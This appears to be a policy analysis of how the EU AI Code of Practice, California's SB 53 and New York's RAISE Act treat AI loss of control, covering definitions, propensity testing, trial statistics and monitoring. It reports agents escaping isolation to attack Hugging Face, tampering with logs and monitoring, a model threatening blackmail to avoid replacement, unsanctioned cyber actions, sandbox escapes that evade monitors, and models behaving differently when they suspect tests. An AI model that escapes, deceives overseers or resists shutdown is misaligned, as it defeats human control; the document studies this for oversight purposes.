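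A lawyer could also argue, more literally, that the developer's own loss counts. Both laws define property to include intangible property, and a leading model's weights are a very valuable trade secret. If the model had put them on a public server, that alone might have cost the developer more than $1 billion. A court may be reluctant to treat a company's commercial loss as a catastrophe, but the wording of the definition permits that reading.

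Under the 2025 bill, the copying would not have been a critical harm, because nobody was hurt and the developer could still use everything it had.

### An agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes

Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop and it carries on for ten minutes. The cause may be innocent, for example if the agent checks for new messages only between steps and was in the middle of a long one. If ending the process or revoking the agent's password would have stopped it at once, people never lost the ability to shut it down. If nothing else worked, the case fits the Code's definition, because a stop command that takes effect ten minutes late is not reliable.

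The Code sets no time limit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) suggests a flexible one for models that developers use internally. Under its definition, people have lost control when they can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt a model's changes "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms". A ten-minute delay in stopping an agent would not matter if it were sorting holiday photographs, but would be far too long if it were deleting a company's backups.

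Under the state laws, the photograph agent poses no catastrophic risk, however openly it ignores the command. An agent that balances a regional power grid during a heatwave might pose one if it detected the command but finished its task first. The two agents could run on the same model with the same propensity and differ only in their affordances. The photograph agent's disobedience is still evidence of how the model might behave on the grid, and a developer that had seen it would find it harder to claim that the grid incident was unforeseeable.

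Neither state law requires developers to be able to stop their models. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping models in only seven, which include the EU AI Act but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### A user releases an agent that nobody can stop

In the last case, a user deliberately releases an agent that nobody can shut down. If the agent depended on a model hosted by the developer, the developer could cut off its access. The user must therefore have a copy of the weights, which either the developer published or someone stole.

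Under the Code, humans can lose control of an agent even when a user gives it up on purpose. The definition refers to humans in general, and the other people who can no longer stop the agent did not choose this. Appendix 1.3 also lists release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as sources of systemic risk, so a signatory that plans to publish weights should consider this case before release.

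People can disagree about who has control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it. Under this definition, the user who wanted an unstoppable agent and got one is in control, at least until the user's goals change.

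The evasion route in the state laws probably doesn't apply here, although this case is close to what many people imagine as AI out of control. The agent does not evade its user, because it does what the user wanted. If the developer published the weights, it had already given up control, so the agent could not evade the developer either. The crime route is more likely to apply. An agent left to run by itself has no meaningful human oversight, so if it carried out a cyberattack that did more than $1 billion in damage, the attack would qualify.

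Under the 2025 bill, a developer was responsible for harm by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable design or security measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended Act dropped this test and requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm. It allows the developer to argue in court that someone else was responsible.

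### Criticism of an undefined phrase

The most detailed criticism of the phrase "loss of control" comes from Stix and colleagues, who say that policymakers still have no definition they can act on. They say this could lead to false alarms over minor events and missed warnings before serious ones. They compare the Code's definition with that of the International AI Safety Report, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The wiped database arguably meets the Code's definition but not the Report's, because people regained control easily.

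The same researchers reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion, which is 30 times SB 53's threshold for property damage, to $550 trillion. The Code's definition has no minimum. Researchers, Californian legislators and the Code's drafters appear to have had events of very different sizes in mind.

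Other critics think the word "control" is itself unclear. Chin and colleagues complain that even extensive discussions of loss of control don't first establish what control is or what exactly people would lose. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena.

Perez criticizes legal provisions on stopping AI because they rarely specify who may stop a system or what evidence justifies doing so. Similarly, the state laws don't define "loss of control", which leaves open whether control is lost when the model first disobeys, when an engineer notices, or when attempts to stop it have failed. This is especially awkward for New York because Governor Hochul objected to the 2025 bill partly for its lack of specificity, yet the amendments introduced the undefined phrase into the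 Act.

### The case for broad wording

The main argument for broad wording is that nobody can list in advance the ways new models will fail. The Code's recitals take this position. They invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and say the Code must be read purposively to stay "effective, relevant, and future-proof".

An incident in July 2026 supports the argument. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Perez, they found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and escaped onto the internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Drafters listing failures in 2025 would probably have included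 a model that copies its weights or refuses to shut down but not a secret message board, which the Code's phrase "reliably direct" covers without amendment.

A broad definition is a minor problem when it only tells a developer what to investigate, as in Appendix 1.4. At worst, the developer spends some time on a risk that turns out to be small. It is a bigger problem when a company must decide within days whether it has a duty to report, as it must under the state laws, which use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it.

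Regulators could reduce that drawback without narrowing the definition by grading events by severity. Stix and colleagues distinguish "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, meaning human extinction. They place the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, close to the $1 billion property threshold in the state laws. New York could adopt similar grades fairly easily, because the amended Act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement it. If that office defined "loss of control", developers would probably use its definition in California too, where the same words are already in force.

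## What the EU Code requires developers to measure

After identifying loss of control as a risk, a signatory of the Code must estimate how likely it is and decide whether to accept it. Commitments 3 and 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describe these two steps, and Appendix 3 sets quality standards for tests. The chapter doesn't prescribe any particular test, number of trials or acceptable rate of bad behaviour.

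Suppose a developer is about to release a model that companies will use to maintain their servers. The developer's engineers worry that the model might sometimes switch off the activity log that staff use to supervise it.

### From background research to a decision

During training, the developer needs to run only lighter tests at checkpoints it chooses, for example whenever it has used a certain amount of computing power. These tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, which apply to the full assessment the developer must carry out before placing the model on the market. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months after running only lighter tests, even though internal use may give the model access to the developer's own systems.

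Commitment 3 starts with information that isn't specific to the model, such as incident databases, research papers and expert interviews. In the server example, the developer would soon find a precedent. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技).

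Measure 3.2 then requires model evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. Suitable methods include red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The developer might have its model maintain simulated servers and count how often it interferes with the log.

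Measure 3.3 then requires the developer to model the risk by describing how the behaviour could lead to harm. Suppose customers run a million sessions a day and the model tries to switch off the log in one of every 10,000. If it has the necessary permission in a tenth of sessions, and staff overlook a tenth of the cases where it succeeds, there will be about one unnoticed case a day (1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1). The developer can reduce that number by changing the model's behaviour, restricting its permissions or improving supervision, but can't calculate it without an estimate of how often the model tries.

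Under Measure 3.4, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely". This gives developers a lot of freedom, since two people could both use "unlikely" for risks that differ a thousandfold.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model after release. They can collect user feedback, offer rewards for reported faults, analyse logs in ways that preserve privacy, or monitor the model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). A developer that sells its own products based on the model must monitor the model in those products too. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought where these exist.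 Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Under Commitment 4, the developer uses the criteria in its framework to decide whether to proceed, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. The criteria must include a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and for the possibility that someone, or the model itself, gets around the safeguards. The developer decides how wide a margin is appropriate.

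### Whether propensity tests are optional

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, "and/or" means that evaluating any one of the four is enough. A developer that tests only whether its model can switch off logging, and not whether it tends to, has arguably met the requirement.

The rest of the text gives this reading some support. The drafters used "and" elsewhere, for example in requiring a description of a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", so they seem to have chosen "and/or" on purpose. Under the Code, the depth of an assessment should also be proportionate to the risk, which is consistent with letting developers skip tests they don't need.

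On the other reading, the risk determines which of the four the developer must assess. The same measure requires the methods to be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". For a chemical attack, a capability test may be enough, because the attacker supplies the intent. Loss of control is different, because the probability that a model escapes control on its own initiative depends on how often it tries.

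The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a method for choosing between the readings. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, by looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of EU law that favours readings under which a provision has practical effect.

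In Measure 3.2, the ordinary meaning favours reading the tests as optional. The surrounding text is mixed. It uses a plain "and" in other places, while Measure 4.1 makes propensities optional by saying that developers "may additionally incorporate" them. The drafters could have used similar wording in Measure 3.2 but did not. It would also be odd if a developer had to consider propensities when identifying a risk, as CSET agrees it must, but could ignore them when measuring the same risk.

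The purpose clearly favours the second reading, and under the Code's own recital on interpretation, purpose is particularly important. Developers therefore probably need to run propensity tests for loss of control in most cases, except where a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, if a model can't find the log even with coaching and good tools, the developer doesn't need to measure how often the model would switch the log off. This exception covers fewer models as capabilities improve.

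A signatory that tested only capabilities could still defend itself by quoting the Code's "and/or". But this narrow reading might not protect it much against Article 55, which imposes a binding duty to assess the sources of systemic risk.

Even on the stricter reading, the developer chooses which behaviours to test, in what setting and how many times. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing requirements also leave developers considerable discretion over biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make their evaluations hard to compare. The problem is probably worse for propensities, because biological tests mostly concern capabilities, which testers have more experience of measuring. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide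 what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

### Risk tiers built on capabilities

Measure 4.1 more clearly requires developers to base risk tiers on capabilities, with propensities as an optional addition. The tiers must also be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers can use another kind of criterion for risks where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so every signatory must have capability tiers for it, even though they seem least suitable for that risk.

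In the server example, a model might reach the first tier if it can switch off the log when told how, and the second if it can do so without alerting a monitor in more than 10% of attempts. Two models could both be in the second tier even if one tries to switch off the log once in 100 sessions and the other once in ten million.

Defenders of capability tiers can point out that a propensity is easier to change than a capability. A new system prompt or a few hours of extra training might make a well-behaved model behave much worse, using capabilities it already had. Capability tiers also require less testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model tries to switch off the log less than once in 100,000 sessions, testers would need about 300,000 trials with no attempts.

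On a literal reading, a developer can leave propensities out of its tiers. But it must justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and its decision must take into account everything it learned under Commitment 3. If a model lacks a dangerous capability, that may be enough justification. If the model has the capability, the developer must argue either that its safeguards would stop the model from using it or that the model is very unlikely to try. The second argument needs evidence about propensity.

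The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation, among other things, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer doesn't have to benchmark propensities. There must be "no known differences" in propensities that would materially increase the risk, but a developer that never measured propensities may not know of any. The Code partly addresses this by telling developers to allow for uncertainty, and by excluding models if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

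### What Appendix 3 demands of a propensity test

The full assessment must meet three scientific standards defined in the glossary. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and detailed inspection of what the model did. A developer testing a propensity therefore shouldn't rely on one wording of the task, because a model that leaves the log alone when the instructions mention security may behave differently when they mention only a deadline.

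External validity is harder to achieve. The results must be "suitably calibrated" as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by varying the test environment and documenting how the test differs from real use. An artificial setting is a smaller problem when testing capabilities, because a model that can break into a simulated network can probably break into a similar real one. A low rate of misbehaviour on a simulated network is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on a real one, because it may be responding to signs that the network is simulated.

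The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, says that determining whether models will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do. It has built simulations in which a model works on safety research inside an AI company, to see whether the model sabotages that research. In 2025 UK AISI tested three Anthropic models this way, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it ran an expanded version of the tests on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The tests roughly meet the standard of external validity, because the setting resembles a job that the models will actually do.

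Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Models usually respond with some randomness, so other testers should expect a similar rate, not identical answers. Publishing the test would help them, but it might also spoil the test because the text could end up in later models' training data. Under the glossary, developers can instead release the materials securely to the AI Office.

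Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which the glossary describes as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and propensities so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to attain. This makes sense for capabilities, but enhancing a propensity would distort its measurement. A more sensible approach is to look for the realistic circumstances in which the behaviour is most common, such as a task the model can finish only by breaking a rule. The appendix supports this, because it also requires elicitation to match the expected context of use, with equivalent tools and software.

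The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Appendix 3.2 to assess tests at eight companies, but it covers dangerous capabilities rather than propensities. One practice it records is "pass@5", which credits a model with success if any of five attempts works. That is reasonable for estimating what a persistent attacker could get, but it would distort a measurement of propensity, because a model that misbehaves in 2% of runs would score 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5).

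The developer must also minimise the risk of deception during tests, and the Code gives sandbagging as an example. In a propensity test, the corresponding problem is that a model behaves better than it otherwise would. The duty covers both problems because the glossary's definition of deception includes undermining oversight after detecting an evaluation. But some standard remedies for sandbagging, such as fine-tuning (extra training) to restore a hidden skill, don't work in propensity tests because they change the behaviour testers want to measure.

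Internal testers must have adequate access to the model, including its chains of thought and, where appropriate, its internal activity. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks. A team running 50 one-hour agent tasks at a time, around the clock, could complete about 24,000 in 20 days. That is enough to find behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, but too few to learn much about behaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

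Independent outside evaluators must also run tests, with the same kind of access and resources. Besides the shortcut for similarly safe models, the Code makes an exception for a developer that searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need "significant domain expertise" in the risk, which relatively few people can have in a field as young as loss of control. The exception could therefore matter more for loss of control than for cyberattacks, where developers can hire from an established profession.

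### No occurrences in 1,000 trials

If the developer runs 1,000 independent trials on simulated servers and the model never touches the log, the 3/n approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate at which it does so, or 3,000 occurrences in a million similar uses. More exactly, the bound is 0.299%, the rate p at which the chance of no occurrences in 1,000 trials, (1 − p)^1000, is 5%.

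The bound of 0.3% is the highest rate that the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. A clean result is quite likely even for a model that has the problem. If the model switches off the log once in 1,000 sessions, 1,000 trials will miss it about 37% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the developer would need roughly three million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Testers might write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to 14%. Usually the runs are only somewhat alike. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction (dividing 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.1) leaves the equivalent of about 170 independent trials and a bound of 1.8%. Writing more scenarios may therefore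 be more useful than repeating old ones, though it takes more work.

Appendix 3 does not require a developer to calculate any of this, although the glossary mentions sample size, statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect) as ways to show internal validity. If a developer reports that it did not observe a behaviour but leaves out the number of trials and scenarios, the AI Office can learn very little from the report.

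### When the model suspects a test

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how the model behaves in use, which is false if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) suggests that models now often recognise tests. The institute tests models before release and tracks their monitorability, or how well monitors can catch them when they do something undesirable. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

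If the 1,000 server trials went the same way, the model would consider the possibility of a test in 960 of them. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it considers that possibility, so those 960 trials don't show how it behaves otherwise. That leaves 40 clean trials, which give an upper bound of 7.2%, or 72,000 occurrences in a million uses where the model suspects nothing. If the model also suspected a test in those 40 trials but didn't write it down, there is no bound. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is bias, not sample size.

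The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. Considering that a situation might be a test is also different from believing that it is one, and a cautious model might well do both in ordinary use. To find out whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, testers have to compare its behaviour with and without that suspicion.

Anthropic has published a related measure. In its audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the share of transcripts at or above the threshold as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection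 is fair, because a developer can't correct a measured rate without knowing at least whether it is too high or too low.

A capability test can also measure a propensity by accident. In a cybersecurity capability test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but the rate applies only to this unusual setting, in which testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on.

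The institute's researchers later replicated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Such a model may behave worse when it suspects a test, in which case the test would overstate how often it misbehaves elsewhere. The researchers still advise treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

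Newer models did better in this setting, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. A developer that can't tell which explanation is right doesn't know whether it has fixed the behaviour.

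Developers could test for such effects by running the same tasks twice, once with signs that the situation is a test and once with signs that it is real. If the rates differ, the ordinary test results are unreliable. Equal rates would be reassuring, though less so if the model detected that both versions were tests. The Code doesn't mention this experiment, but it is a natural way to show external validity, and "state-of-the-art" methods arguably now include something like it.

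Another option is to count how often the behaviour occurs in real use, through the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. The sample is enormous, and most of it is real use. But a monitor has to detect the behaviour, and the UK institute found that this is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

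In one of its experiments, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes runs in which it refused to try. It refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. Neither the 45% nor the 16% figure measures how often the model would try to escape without being told to.

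The institute also gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning becomes less informative as the model can work out more without writing. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

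The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. For a developer under the Code, a count from monitoring is a lower limit on the number of real cases. If the monitor catches half of all cases, 50 recorded cases mean about 100 real ones. The developer has to test the monitor separately to learn what share it catches. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for such limitations.

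### Guidance, contracts and standards from the EU

The AI Office has begun to buy some of the missing methods. The European Commission's 2025 call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six lots, including one on loss of control. Contractors will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". They will also develop tests that the Commission keeps private, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessments. Private tests are especially useful for propensities because developers can't train their models on them and a model is less likely to recognise them.

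The EU AI Act Newsletter puts the total value of the lots at €9.08 million, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists €1.8 million for the loss-of-control lot. The sixth lot pays for software that the AI Office can use to test models as agents. The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Equivalent work on loss of control could give the AI Office its own figures to compare with a developer's.

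The European Commission has also considered who should do the testing. On 12 June 2026, its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators, planned for 15 July. The results appear in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A separate Commission *Call for participants*, for a workshop on "embedded evaluations", presumably concerns evaluators who work inside a developer. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed something similar, placing EU safety teams in frontier labs. Evaluators inside a company could see how its models behave in real internal work, which would avoid part of the problem of artificial tests.

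Research under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, may also help in the longer term. According to Ideal-ist, one call is for new methods of evaluating general-purpose models, to support both the AI Office and developers' own assessments. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, whose purpose is a "coherent application of the Code", according to the European Commission.

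None of this amounts to a harmonised standard, and the Commission does not appear to have published a method or threshold for measuring loss-of-control propensities. The AI Office could still use its power to request information and ask every signatory which loss-of-control behaviours it tested, in how many scenarios and trials, and how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test. It used the same power on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

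## What California and New York require developers to assess

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a large developer to write down how it assesses catastrophic risk and then to follow what it has written. Neither law has anything like the Code's Appendix 3, and the developer chooses the tests and decides whether to measure propensities at all. In practice, a developer that commits to more assessment in writing has more legal obligations.

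### The contents of a frontier framework

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Five concern how the company organises its safety work: following national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", using third parties to assess risks and mitigations, updating the framework, securing unreleased model weights, and setting up internal governance.

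Three more subjects cover the assessment itself. The developer defines thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy the model or "use it extensively internally". These provisions don't call for any mitigation if a model stays below every capability threshold, even if it often misleads the people supervising it.

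The other two subjects relate more closely to propensities. One is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. These include some cases where a model deceives its developer, so the framework has to explain how the company would notice those cases. The other is risk from the company's internal use of its models.

SB 53 doesn't specify which capabilities need thresholds, how to test for them, or what score counts as crossing one. For cyberattacks, one company could set its threshold at completing half of a set of simulated intrusions without help, while another could ask three of its engineers whether the model seems dangerous, and both would have described an approach. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.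 "Whether" slightly overstates their freedom, because a developer could hardly describe how it defines thresholds if it had none.

Legislators may not have meant "capabilities" to exclude tendencies. The analysis describes all three routes to catastrophe in SB 53, including evading control, as capabilities. It cites two examples of "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight": models sometimes tried to hack their opponent when losing at chess, and Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated in a test that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Both experiments recorded what models did, and "sometimes" roughly indicates how often.

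California's Attorney General could therefore argue that a threshold for evasion must reflect how readily a model evades control. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which would help this argument. But the ordinary meaning of "capabilities" and AI developers' use of the word both count against it.

### Circumventing oversight inside the company

Of SB 53's framework duties, the internal-use clause comes closest to naming a disposition. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer can't omit these risks merely because it thinks they are remote.

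The phrase probably comes from a warning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The committee analysis quotes the warning that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives, including circumventing oversight mechanisms". A capability test would not reveal whether a model had acquired such a disposition.

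Even so, a developer could write a plausible answer to the clause without measuring any propensity. For example, a company might use agents to maintain its own training servers, where an agent could switch off the activity log that staff use to supervise it. The company could report, based on capability tests, that the model can't switch off the log unnoticed even with coaching. That would be a good answer if it were true, but the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox experiment showed that it is becoming harder to give.

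The company could also deny all agents permission to change the log. This takes little effort and works well for a single log. It works less well if the company also wants agents to maintain the monitoring software, because they need broad permissions for that job.

Monitoring is the third option, and its value depends on how often the model tries to switch off the log, which the company hasn't measured. Suppose the agents run 200,000 sessions a day and a monitor catches 95% of attempts. The monitor will miss about one attempt every 100 days if the model tries once in a million sessions, but ten a day if it tries once in 1,000. A company that counts the attempts its monitor catches will learn something about the propensity, but SB 53 doesn't require it to count them or to find out what share the monitor catches.

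A more careful developer could assume that its model always tries to get around oversight, and then test whether the controls hold. This is arguably safer than trusting a low measured rate of such attempts, since a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. But the developer still would not know how often the controls will be needed.

The duty is to describe an approach, and a court would probably accept one based on access limits and monitoring if the developer explained why these were enough. The contrary argument, that a propensity measurement is required, relies on the word "assessing", because a developer can hardly assess how foreseeable circumvention is without some idea of how often the model attempts it.

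### What New York changes

The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, lists the same ten subjects in almost the same words. Its capability thresholds and its clause on circumventing oversight match California's. The main difference is in the introduction to the list, where New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

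This could matter if a company writes in its framework only that it "uses a range of evaluations to assess loss of control". That might pass as a description of an approach in California, but New York's Attorney General could object that it names no evaluation and gives no detail. A company will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may also improve the document that Californians read.

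A rule that requires more detail about tests doesn't require more tests. A developer that runs only capability tests can describe them in detail, including the number of attempts and the tools it gave the model, without reporting how often the model misbehaves unprompted.

New York's rulemaking office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the office as an important protection that California lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

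The office could probably require developers to publish the number of trials behind each result, or to disclose whether they measured propensities. Its power to make them run a propensity test is less clear, because a developer could object that such a rule adds a duty instead of implementing one. No California agency has a comparable power over frameworks. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

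### Tests and unsafe models under the 2025 bill

The bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced three months later would have required more. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer would have had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to cover whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control in a way that increased that risk. It also had to cover misuse, modification, combination with other software, and use of the model to create another frontier model.

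"Could evade" describes a capability, so a developer might have met this requirement without measuring how often its model tried to evade. But the developer also had to record its tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Anyone with access to them could have seen whether and how thoroughly the developer had looked for unprompted attempts.

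The bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this prohibition first among the differences from SB 53, under the heading "strict liability". The label doesn't quite fit, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on its probability and on the precautions the developer took. If a model can escape control, the probability of harm depends on how often it would try. The prohibition would therefore have given developers a stronger reason to measure propensities than the testing clause did.

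The 2025 bill would also have covered more of companies' internal use of models. It defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for purposes such as training, development or evaluation, so a company that let an agent run its payroll would have deployed the model. Under the amended Act, deployment means making the model available to a third party. The 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction to stop a violation, but the amended Act provides only for a civil penalty when a developer violates its framework.

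SB 1047 contained a similar ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither state's current law has one. The amended RAISE Act prohibits large developers from operating a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. That statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details, and a developer can file it without running any tests.

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | 2025 New York bill |
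|---|---|---|---|
| Detail required | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | "In detail", the testing procedure |
| What the developer assesses | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Same | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether the model could evade control |
| Circumventing oversight during internal use | Framework must address it | Same | No separate clause |
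| Replicable test records | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Deploying a model of unreasonable risk | No general ban | No general ban | Banned |
| State power to add requirements for frameworks | None | Office may make implementing rules | None |

### How a promise becomes a duty

The leading developers published frameworks before any law required them to, as SB 53's findings acknowledge. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that it was not yet clear whether companies' actions matched their frameworks. Both laws now make the frameworks enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply is itself a violation, so the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the failure made the model more dangerous.

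Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that skips a promised test would therefore commit a second violation by claiming to have run it.

A framework can create a duty to withhold a model. If a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that tries to disable monitoring in more than one of every 10,000 sessions, it would break state law by releasing a model it had found to exceed that limit. The developer could have avoided this duty by not making the promise.

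A developer can also withdraw its promise to run a test. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither statute sets a standard for the justification or requires anyone to approve it. A developer that expects its next model to fail a promised test could therefore remove the test first, as long as it published a justification.

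### Two developers with equally risky models

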